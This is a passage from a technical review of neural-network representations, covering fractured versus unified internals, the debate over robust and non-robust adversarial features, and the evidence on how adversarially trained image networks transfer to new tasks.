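Do and colleagues also replaced human judgement with a score. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is

(number of weights whose change leaves the object recognizable) / (number of non-zero weights)

They then tried to improve trained networks by pruning. Their method finds pairs of units in the same layer with nearly identical activations, removes one of each pair, retrains the network and repeats. In one case this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more symmetric units. Networks pruned this way scored above zero on all three pictures, while three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same size. For each picture, the score also peaked at an intermediate depth.

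However, the score measures only whether the object survives a change, so a weight that barely affects the picture counts as a success even though changing it does nothing meaningful. Do and colleagues' theoretical explanation also has a gap. They argue that nearly every network that fits the picture should be well organized at the ideal width and depth, but their own table puts the expected share at only 0.3% for a picture with three basic parts.

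In an experiment relevant to the objection about single targets, one network learned to draw three pictures, and its units became disorganized again, even with the same pruning. More variety therefore doesn't automatically unify a representation, although three unrelated pictures encourage shared computation much less than many versions of one object would.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained the butterfly network again and found the same disorder. This isn't a fully independent replication, because two of the four researchers, Lehman and Stanley, also proposed the original hypothesis. The team then tried to make gradient descent produce more regular internals. They added an autoencoder that tries to rebuild the main network's activations, and trained the main network to minimize

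task loss + λ × (autoencoder's reconstruction error)

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. In one version, the autoencoder has to compress each unit's picture of 65,536 pixels into two numbers, which is easier if the picture is regular. The researchers rescale the activations first, so that the main network can't reduce the error by making them all small. They also train the autoencoder only on the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it might learn to accommodate the irregular ones.

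The best networks had more symmetric units, so open-ended evolution isn't the only way to get such units. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

Sheppard and colleagues also measured generalization, using a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks often show grokking, in which they master the training problems early but start solving unseen ones only much later. The table gives the median steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems, with successful runs out of eight in brackets. Attention weights control how much the transformer draws on each symbol in the problem.

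| What the autoencoder compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| One attention weight across many problems | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| One unit across many problems | 48,000 (7) | no median (1) |
| A layer's units for one problem | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

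The fastest version cut the number of steps by a factor of 12 with weight decay and 114 without it, although each step takes more computation. Part of the benefit may come from restricting the activations to a few dimensions. With weight decay, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also sped up learning when it compressed a whole layer, to 33,000 steps for attention weights and 41,000 for units. The trained autoencoder was faster still, which suggests that learning which patterns are regular also helps. But the unseen problems came from the original task, so the experiment didn't test transfer to a new one.

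Sheppard and colleagues find mixed evidence for large language models. Some models represent days of the week and counting with regular geometric structures, which suggests unified concepts. But they also cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that preserved its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of rarer ones. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring fracture directly in a large model.

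### Equal scores and the next task

Ordinary training does not directly favor a unified network, because the loss depends only on the output. Thomas (2025) develops this point mathematically, but without experiments, in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, arguing that models can match on everything an observer can measure and still respond differently when someone edits their internal mechanisms.

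Kornblith and colleagues had already found that networks with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ widely in how well they transfer. Kumar and colleagues extend the idea to networks that agree on every possible input, but they didn't measure how well those networks learn a new task.

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning both skull networks to draw a skull with an open mouth, using pixels from only the right half. If the hypothesis is correct, the evolved network should need fewer steps and draw the left half more accurately. To test forgetting, they could train both networks on an unrelated picture and then measure how quickly each relearns the skull. The comparison should also include networks trained by gradient descent with and without the pressure towards regularity, to separate the effect of fracture from that of evolution. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report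 by Lehman and Stanley whose title states that unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting.

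## Robust and non-robust features entangled in one network

Entanglement can also describe which patterns in a picture a network responds to. The fragile patterns that its non-robust features respond to may be parts of larger, robust shapes, as whiskers are part of a cat, or they may be quirks of the data set unrelated to those shapes.

### Useful, robust and non-robust

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defines robust and non-robust features for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

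- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is *robust* if the correlation survives the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture, so that the average of [the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] is at least some γ > 0.
- A useful feature is *non-robust* if that second average is negative.

Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of pictures of hearts and squares. In every heart, 100 pixels along the outline are 0.2 brighter than average, and in every square they are 0.2 darker. Four pixels in a corner differ in the same way, because the pictures of hearts and squares came from different cameras. An attacker can change each picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5.

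| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 outline pixels | 1 | 0.75 |
| Four of the outline pixels | 1 | −0.25 |
| The four corner pixels | 1 | −0.25 |

An attack on the whole outline must spread over 100 pixels and shifts each by only 0.05, while an attack on four pixels can shift each by 0.25, which is enough to reverse the signal. Ordinary training rewards all three features equally, but adversarial training favours the whole outline. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the size of the attack, and all three would be robust if the limit were 0.1.

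The definition of a non-robust feature also covers some features that seem to be useful only because of a robust component. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a useful, non-robust feature. In Goh's example, mixing the whole outline equally with four pixels of random noise gives a usefulness of 0.71 without an attack and −0.19 with one, although all the predictive information comes from the outline. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural images. The case for non-robust features therefore depends more on experiments than on the definition.

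### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels looked wrong. To make these pictures, they took each training picture, chose a new label at random, and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to the new class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. They then tested the newly trained networks on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

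In a stricter version, every picture got the label of the class after its own in a fixed order, so robust features consistently pointed to the wrong class. If dogs always have the label "frog", a network that learns from the overall shape of a dog will label real dogs as frogs.

The researchers used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet that sorts some of its classes into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

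| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The slight alterations must therefore contain patterns that help classify natural images. When Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with a robust network instead of an ordinary one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with next-class labels.

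The stricter version also rules out Goh's mixtures as the main explanation. An attack on such a mixture would flip only its useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the intact robust part with the wrong label and fail on natural pictures.

The same idea helps explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool others, if different networks learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned more from the altered pictures were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that useful non-robust features also occur in medical data, not just in everyday photographs.

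Not every adversarial example relies on such features. Nakkiran constructed some that fooled their target network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about natural pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that both kinds of example exist.

### Whiskers or quirks

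These experiments don't reveal what the non-robust features respond to. Springer and colleagues distinguish three types of feature:

- *Type A* features are robust and respond to large patterns that people recognize, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- *Type B* features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those same patterns, such as the texture of the dog's nose.
- *Type C* features are non-robust and respond to predictive quirks of the data set that have nothing to do with the larger patterns.

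In the example of hearts and squares, the whole outline is Type A, four of its pixels are Type B, and the corner pixels are Type C. Types B and C score identically under the formal definition, so telling them apart requires a different kind of test. Springer and colleagues hypothesize that many of the non-robust features in ordinary networks are Type B. If so, adversarial changes look like noise to people even though they alter pieces of meaningful shapes.

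### Testing one kind of feature on the other

Their test trains a classifier on non-robust features and then shows it pictures in which only robust features are useful:

1. They trained a "zero-robust" classifier on altered pictures with random labels, following the method of Ilyas and colleagues. Robust features should be useless for predicting these labels, so the classifier should learn only non-robust ones.
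2. They trained a separate, robust network at some robustness level ε.
3. They used the robust network to make new test pictures. For each original, they started from another, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's representation of it closely matched its representation of the original. The new picture kept the original's label.
4. They measured the zero-robust classifier's accuracy on these "robustified" pictures.

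The example of hearts and squares shows why accuracy above chance would suggest Type B features. Suppose the robust network responds only to the whole outline, the original is a heart and the starting picture is a square. Matching the representation means brightening all 100 outline pixels, so a classifier that uses four of those pixels will now predict "heart". The corner pixels don't change, so a classifier that uses them will still predict "square". Since the starting pictures are random, this second classifier will be right only half the time.

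Some evidence suggests that the method filters out non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier used it to make a training set. A network given ordinary training on that set was 48% accurate under attacks of size 0.25, compared with 4% for one trained the same way on the original data.

For ε from 1/16 to 1, the zero-robust classifier scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. It scored 24–31% on ImageNet-9, the nine-group data set at a lower resolution, where Springer and colleagues put chance at about 11%.

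Scores on CIFAR-10 were higher still at smaller values of ε, reaching 35% at 1/256, but those results are weaker evidence about entanglement. The training pictures were altered by up to 0.5, and a network trained to resist changes of 1/256 can still rely on features that a change of 0.5 would erase. Its test pictures may therefore contain ordinary non-robust patterns. The results at ε = ½ and ε = 1 are the most informative.

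### Robust feature leakage

Random labels don't completely prevent a classifier from learning robust features. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, it has no correlation with the labels. But the attacker then nudges every picture towards its new label, by 0.1 in this example:

| Picture | New label | Feature after the attack |
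|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 |

The average is now 0.1 for pictures labeled "cat" and −0.1 for those labeled "dog". A linear classifier trained on these pictures would give the feature a small positive weight, which would be enough to classify every natural cat and dog correctly. The feature is robust, because a change of 0.1 can't reverse its sign, yet the classifier would have learned it from the alterations alone.

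Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify mathematically, and trained a new linear classifier on only those features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on natural test pictures, though nonlinear robust features might leak more. With next-class labels, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so there was no sign of helpful leakage.

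Leakage could therefore explain the zero-robust classifier's 21–23% on CIFAR-10. The two figures come from different test images and kinds of classifier, but they show the effect is large enough to matter.

Springer and colleagues anticipated this problem and also trained a "negative-robust" classifier on next-class labels. Any robust features it learns should lead it to wrong answers, so leakage should lower its score instead of raising it. This table compares the classifiers on the most informative test pictures.

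| Data set and classifier | Original test pictures | Robustified, ε = ½ | Robustified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, zero-robust | 46.8% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, negative-robust | 21.9% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary | 94.8% | 54.6% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet-9, zero-robust | 49.2% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, negative-robust | 38.3% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

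Over the wider range of ε from 1/16 to 1, the negative-robust classifier scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on ImageNet-9.

### CIFAR-10: a small effect

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten equal classes, so random guessing would rarely score more than about 0.6 points away from 10%. Scores of 13–14% are therefore clearly above chance. Because robust features push the negative-robust classifier towards wrong answers, Springer and colleagues treat its score as a lower bound on what Type B features can achieve.

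However, they report no repeated training runs for this comparison, and training details seem to matter a lot. Their negative-robust classifier reached only 21.9% on the original test pictures, half the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with the same kind of labels. It is unclear whether a better classifier would have scored much higher on the robustified pictures.

The robustified pictures may also contain some non-robust patterns that aren't part of any larger shape. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on such pictures, and it had 85% accuracy on natural test pictures but only 22% under attacks of size 0.5. The network may have learned from small parts of robust patterns, as the Type B hypothesis predicts, or from other fragile patterns that the robust network hadn't fully learned to ignore.

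So the CIFAR-10 results are modest evidence that some non-robust features overlap with robust ones. They don't show that most do.

### ImageNet-9: a doubtful baseline

The apparently stronger ImageNet-9 results depend on a doubtful baseline. The negative-robust classifier scored about twice the supposed chance level of 11%, but that level is correct only if the nine groups are equally common or the classifier's guesses are evenly spread, and neither seems likely.

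The "dog" group combines 118 of the data set's 203 ImageNet classes, while the "frog" group has only three. Springer and colleagues don't mention balancing the groups. They report about 200,000 training pictures, but nine equal groups would contain only about 35,000, since three ImageNet classes contain at most about 3,900. More than half of the test pictures therefore probably show dogs.

This matters because each robustified picture starts from another test picture and may keep many of its non-robust patterns. A classifier that recognized only the starting picture would match the label 11% of the time if the groups were equal in size. If the groups are as uneven as the class counts suggest, it would often predict "dog" and often be right by chance, scoring about 37% overall. A score of 24% could therefore arise without any overlap between robust and non-robust features.

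The imbalance could also lower the score. Under the next-class rule, most of the training pictures would show dogs labeled "cat", which might make the classifier answer "cat" too often. The true baseline is unknown. Reporting accuracy separately for each group, or repeating the test with equal groups, would settle the question. Until then, the smaller effect on CIFAR-10 is the better evidence.

### What adversarial changes look like

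In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the adversarial changes that 270 networks produced for the same picture. A change made for a single network looked like noise, but the averages often showed the outline of the object. When people saw only the average change and chose from 20 classes, they named the original object 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

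Menn and colleagues then applied each averaged change to only the object or only the background. Altering the object reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 32–37%, while altering the background reduced it only to 61–69%, even though the background was slightly larger. This fits the idea that attacks exploit parts of the object. But averaging keeps what the networks have in common, so it could hide features that only some of them use.

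In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,140 unaltered ImageNet pictures that a robust network classified correctly and an ordinary one got wrong. Removing the fine detail from these pictures corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's mistakes, so the detail had been misleading it. When they transplanted the fine detail into other pictures, the mistaken label carried over in only 0.17% of cases.

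The misleading patterns evidently depend on the rest of their own picture, unlike a camera mark, which would work in any picture. This makes them closer to Type B than to a free-standing Type C pattern. However, both networks had classified the other pictures correctly, so those pictures may have contained enough evidence for the right answer to outweigh the transplanted detail. A pattern can also depend on its surroundings without being part of a robust shape.

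### Shared patterns and overlapping directions

The Type B hypothesis is about what features respond to in the picture, not how the network arranges them internally. Suppose a network has one unit for the whole outline of a heart and another for four pixels of that outline. The features are entangled in the sense of Springer and colleagues because they share an input pattern. But each has its own unit, so their directions are at right angles and there is no superposition. Conversely, a network with too few units might give the outline and the corner pixels overlapping directions, although they have no pixels in common.

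Springer and colleagues didn't measure the angles between feature directions, so their results neither support nor contradict the idea that interference causes adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) examines this idea in networks that reconstruct their own inputs, and argues that adversarial training removes non-robust features partly because their directions interfere harmfully with those of other features.

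When the outline and its four pixels are represented by different units, a linear probe can give the fragile unit zero weight and still recover the whole outline. But erasing those four pixels from the picture to remove the fragile pattern also weakens the outline signal, from 1 to 0.96.

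## How adversarially robust networks transfer: the measurements

Robust networks do better than ordinary ones on some new tasks, despite their lower accuracy on the original task. The main evidence is their accuracy on unaltered pictures from the new task. This accuracy differs from robustness on the new task and from the transfer of attacks, in which a picture altered to fool one network also fools another. A good result on one of these measures doesn't imply a good result on the others.

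### Accuracy on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 two and four times as wide. They trained each at ε = 0 and at nine robustness levels from 0.01 to 5. ImageNet accuracy fell as ε rose, from 75.8% to 56.1% for ResNet-50.

They then reused the networks on twelve other datasets. For each dataset, they picked the best network and robustness level using one set of training runs and measured accuracy with another, so that lucky runs wouldn't favour the robust networks. The table compares the best ordinary network with the best robust one.

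| Dataset | Linear probe, ordinary | Linear probe, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Scenes | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
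| Birds | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

With linear probes, the robust networks were clearly better than standard ones on nine datasets and about equal on the other three. The gains were by far the largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With fine-tuning, no gain exceeded about 3 points. The best robust networks were also slightly better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects.

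Several of the smaller gains depend on an odd result from the widest network. Moving from ε = 0 to ε = 0.01 raised its probe accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 69.3% on food. A change of size 0.01 amounts to shifting one colour value of one pixel by less than three of its 255 brightness steps, so it's hard to see why resisting it would matter so much. The narrower networks showed no comparable jump. On birds, food, scenes and Caltech-256, no robustness level improved the narrower networks by much more than one point. Salman and colleagues report training all the networks the same way, so the cause is unclear. The jump also complicates their finding that robust networks keep improving with width while ordinary ones level off.

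They suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy separately help transfer. To test this, they held ε at 3 and compared six other network designs. The designs with higher ImageNet accuracy were also more accurate on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% among ordinary versions of the same designs.

### Why the best robustness level varies

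The next table shows linear-probe accuracy for ResNet-50 at several robustness levels. The last two columns give the average accuracy on the ten datasets other than CIFAR, first with the original images and then with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged again.

| ε | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Other ten, original | Other ten, low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 79.6% | 57.9% | 67.2% | 36.4% |
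| 0.05 | 75.6% | 83.8% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 91.1% | 74.2% | 67.2% | 46.3% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 92.9% | 77.1% | 66.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 79.4% | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 94.2% | 78.2% | 58.1% | 47.1% |

On CIFAR, accuracy rises steeply up to ε = 3. On the other ten datasets, no single value of ε beats ordinary training by more than 0.6 points on average, and high values do much worse. Choosing ε separately for each dataset can produce larger gains, such as 4.6 points on aircraft at ε = 1.

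Salman and colleagues suggest that the best level of robustness depends on how fine the differences between classes are. They imagine a task in which one pixel has the value δ in one class and 0 in the other, and every other pixel is always 0. An ordinary network should transfer perfectly, however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes up to ε may miss the pixel if δ is smaller than ε.

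Real networks are less clear-cut than this example. An ordinary network may discard a detail that it didn't need for ImageNet classification, and a robust one may still represent that detail weakly, because adversarial training only requires stable answers on the original task. But the example explains why a small ε would work better for a task that depends on fine detail.

It also explains why resolution might matter. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide and the networks take inputs 224 pixels wide, so each original pixel is enlarged to a block of about 49. Enlarging makes a change to one original pixel about seven times as large by the measure that defines ε. A difference of 0.1 between two classes becomes 0.7, which is too large for a network trained at ε = 0.5 to have learned to ignore.

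The low-resolution test treated all twelve datasets the same way, and most of the differences between them disappeared. ResNet-50's best ε was between 1 and 5 on every dataset, whereas with the original images it had ranged from 0 for flowers to 3 for CIFAR.

This supports the hypothesis, but the test changed two things at once. Shrinking the pictures removed detail that ordinary networks may rely on, and enlarging them again magnified the differences that remained. The robust networks' accuracy also fell, but by less, from 61.6% to 48.6% at ε = 3, compared with a fall from 67.2% to 36.4% for the ordinary network. The large gains on CIFAR are therefore probably due in large part to its low resolution.

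### Transfer with few examples

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of training data for the new task. They started from one ordinary and three robust ResNet-50s, and retrained the output layer and between zero and nine of the network's blocks of layers. Across six target datasets, ten training-set sizes and about fifteen repetitions, they trained 14,400 networks.

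The best robust network, trained at ε = 3, was more accurate than the ordinary one on all six datasets when the researchers retrained three blocks. Its advantage was largest with few training images. It also learned faster, and with 3,200 images it was ahead on every dataset after 11 passes through the data.

The gains were largest on photographs of house numbers and on handwritten Japanese characters, which Utrera and colleagues describe as the datasets least like ImageNet. Both datasets also contain very small images, so low resolution may have contributed. In a separate test on Caltech-101, the robust network did better than the ordinary one on low-resolution images and on images with fine detail removed.

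Utrera and colleagues found that CIFAR favoured a lower ε than their other datasets, while Salman and colleagues found that it favoured a higher one. The results may differ because the two groups compared CIFAR with different datasets. Salman and colleagues' other datasets were mostly detailed photographs, whereas those of Utrera and colleagues included digits and characters, and CIFAR could fall between the two. Utrera and colleagues also based their conclusion on only two levels, both strong, which let each colour value change by at most 4/255 or 8/255 of the full range.

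### A 2026 comparison on 19 datasets

Adversarial training did worse in a newer comparison. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) mainly studies networks that learn from event cameras, which record changes in brightness, but it also includes an adversarially trained ResNet-34 for comparison. In linear-probe tests on 19 datasets, that network averaged 71.7% accuracy, against 73.5% for the ordinary network.

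| Dataset | Ordinary network | Change with adversarial training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | +14.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | +10.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 89.9% | +5.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.3% | +2.9 |
| Pets | 90.5% | −3.2 |
| Cars | 46.9% | −8.7 |
| Textures | 60.1% | −9.1 |
| Flowers | 85.3% | −9.4 |
| Food | 61.4% | −9.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 49.6% | −12.3 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on 12 of the 19 datasets. Two of the 19, ImageNet-v2 and a set of sketches, hardly count as new tasks because they use the same classes as ImageNet. Excluding them, adversarial training still lowered accuracy by about one point on average.

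Kihara and colleagues didn't design their comparison to find the best robust network. They used a single, strong robustness level of 8/255, and trained the robust network for 50 passes through the data instead of 120, with less varied pictures.

Even so, the result agrees with the earlier data better than you would think from the headlines. In Salman and colleagues' figures, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 did worse than the ordinary one on nine of the twelve datasets, and 1.6 points worse on average. The favourable results depend on choosing ε to suit the task. An engineer who uses one strongly robust network for every task should expect large gains on small, coarse images and losses on detailed photographs.

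The gains on coarse images aren't unique to adversarial training. Kihara and colleagues trained another ResNet-34 partly to imitate the predictions of an event-camera network. Its largest gains were on the same four datasets, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and handwritten digits, and its average over all 19 datasets rose to 75.1%.

### Robustness on the new task

Starting from an ordinary pretrained network can make a new task easier to learn but the resulting network easier to attack. *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) compares ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a new task with ResNet-18s trained on that task from scratch. Each cell in the table gives the result for the network trained from scratch, followed by the result for the fine-tuned one. The standard attack improves its changes to the input over ten steps,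 and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of several attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary pictures | Standard attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 89.8% | 40.2% / 15.7% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 92.0% | 56.0% / 27.9% | 3.5% / 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 95.5% | 57.3% / 1.3% | 18.6% / 0.4% |
| Printed letters | 100% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 2.9% | 99.7% / 0.0% |

Under the standard attack, pretraining appeared to reduce robustness on every dataset, but the results under AutoAttack were mixed. The networks trained from scratch on pets and flowers lost most of their apparent robustness, and on flowers the fine-tuned network did better. Pretraining clearly reduced robustness on CIFAR-10 and the letters, where it added almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures. Linear probes were even more fragile than fine-tuned networks, and none scored above 10.3% under the standard attack on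 any of the seven datasets in the study.

In a 2020 study by Shafahi and colleagues, cited by Utrera and colleagues, robust networks lost robustness as fine-tuning changed more of their layers. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that even when a network starts out robust, high robustness on a new task still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning, which can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Using an attack that computes each change in one step cut the training time by a factor of four and reduced robustness by only 0.39 to 1.39 points on average.

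Blur, noise and bad weather test a different kind of robustness because they aren't chosen to fool the network. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) measured how much of its score a network loses under 15 such corruptions. They first tested ResNet-50s trained on deliberately degraded pictures. With the ImageNet layers frozen, the benefit partly carried over. In object detection, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 36% of its score to noise, while the best of the specially trained ones lost 16%.

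Fine-tuning the whole network weakened this benefit. An ordinary Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, then kept more of its score in detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel) than the specially trained ResNets did. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust.

Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had released. The one trained at ε = 0.1 lost the least accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, but after fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, it lost the most. The networks trained at higher ε lost a smaller share of their score on the new tasks, although they started from lower scores on undamaged pictures. These results suggest that robustness to corruptions on ImageNet doesn't predict robustness on the new task. This fits the data better than Yamada and Otani's broader conclusion that adversarial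 training doesn't help robustness carry over.

Robustness to one kind of image corruption can also fail to transfer to others. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), training on blurred images made vision transformers better at classifying new blurred images, but not images corrupted in other ways.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

A representation can serve a linear probe very well without being robust. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes the vision transformer DINOv2 as the best self-supervised network of its time for linear probes on ImageNet. Yet DINOv2 was extremely vulnerable to adversarial attacks, even those that targeted only its representation and used no information about the task.

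Researchers can test CLIP's robustness on new tasks without training it on them, because it classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. This is called zero-shot classification. The usual test, described in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), is to adversarially fine-tune CLIP on one dataset, often ImageNet, and then attack it on others.

Some robustness carries over. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a CLIP network adversarially fine-tuned on 100,000 captioned web pictures was tested on 14 datasets. It averaged 56.1% on ordinary pictures, 35.1% under a standard attack and 33.6% under AutoAttack. The attacks made only very small changes, altering each colour value by at most 1/255. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), larger CLIP networks did better on both ordinary and attacked pictures.

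CLIP's text encoder is also vulnerable to adversarial changes. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust fine-tuning of the image encoder also works for larger CLIP models, but that a model resists changes to both images and text only if both encoders are robust.

These tests don't show whether adversarial training would improve a transformer's accuracy on new tasks, as it sometimes does for ResNets. They mainly measure robustness, and zero-shot classification doesn't involve a probe. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) treats the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures as a drawback to reduce. Kihara and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets.

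*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) is a theoretical study of simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Each task is to tell apart classes that follow bell-curve distributions. After adversarial pretraining on such tasks, a deep enough model given enough ordinary examples approaches the lowest possible error under attack, even on tasks it hasn't seen. But its accuracy on unaltered inputs can be lower than without adversarial pretraining, and unlimited data doesn't remove this gap.

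### Do attacks and non-robust features carry over?

An attack made for a pretrained network can still work after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for a network pretrained on ImageNet, meaning a single pattern that changes the network's prediction when added to almost any picture. The pattern sharply reduced the accuracy of networks fine-tuned from the pretrained network, but had little effect on networks trained from scratch. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned networks inherited specific weaknesses.

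Attacks also transfer between networks that share no weights, but the training method affects how well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning, which gives similar representations to altered copies of the same picture; masked modelling, which fills in hidden parts of a picture; and diffusion, which removes added noise. Attacks transferred well between three different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same.

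The same group asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised training. They used a robust supervised network to make a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features, and an ordinary one to make a version with non-robust features. They trained networks on each version with all four methods, then measured the accuracy of linear probes on natural test pictures. Relative usefulness is

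(probe accuracy after training on the altered pictures) / (probe accuracy after training on the originals)

For each version, they took the lowest value among the four methods, which was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.14 with diffusion. Robust features scored 0.88 with supervised training and 0.86 with diffusion.

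Li and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and not "real" features, may be too strong. Without labels, training does little to make a network learn a faint pattern that accounts for only a tiny part of the picture, even if the pattern predicts the class. Contrastive learning also alters colours and crops pictures, which could erase such patterns before the network can learn them. Because the classes stayed the same throughout, the experiment tests whether features work under another training method, not whether they help with a new task.

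## Does entanglement explain why robust features transfer differently?

Robust networks do much better than ordinary ones on small, coarse pictures when tested with linear probes, and often worse on detailed photographs. Fine-tuning shrinks most of these differences. An explanation based on entanglement has to fit this whole pattern better than explanations that don't involve entanglement.

### Patterns that many networks share

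One proposal is that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust shapes. Different ordinary networks may rely on different parts, but a robust network has to respond to the whole shape, so its features overlap with those of all the ordinary networks. If patterns that many networks find useful are also useful for new tasks, a probe on the robust network should do well on those tasks.

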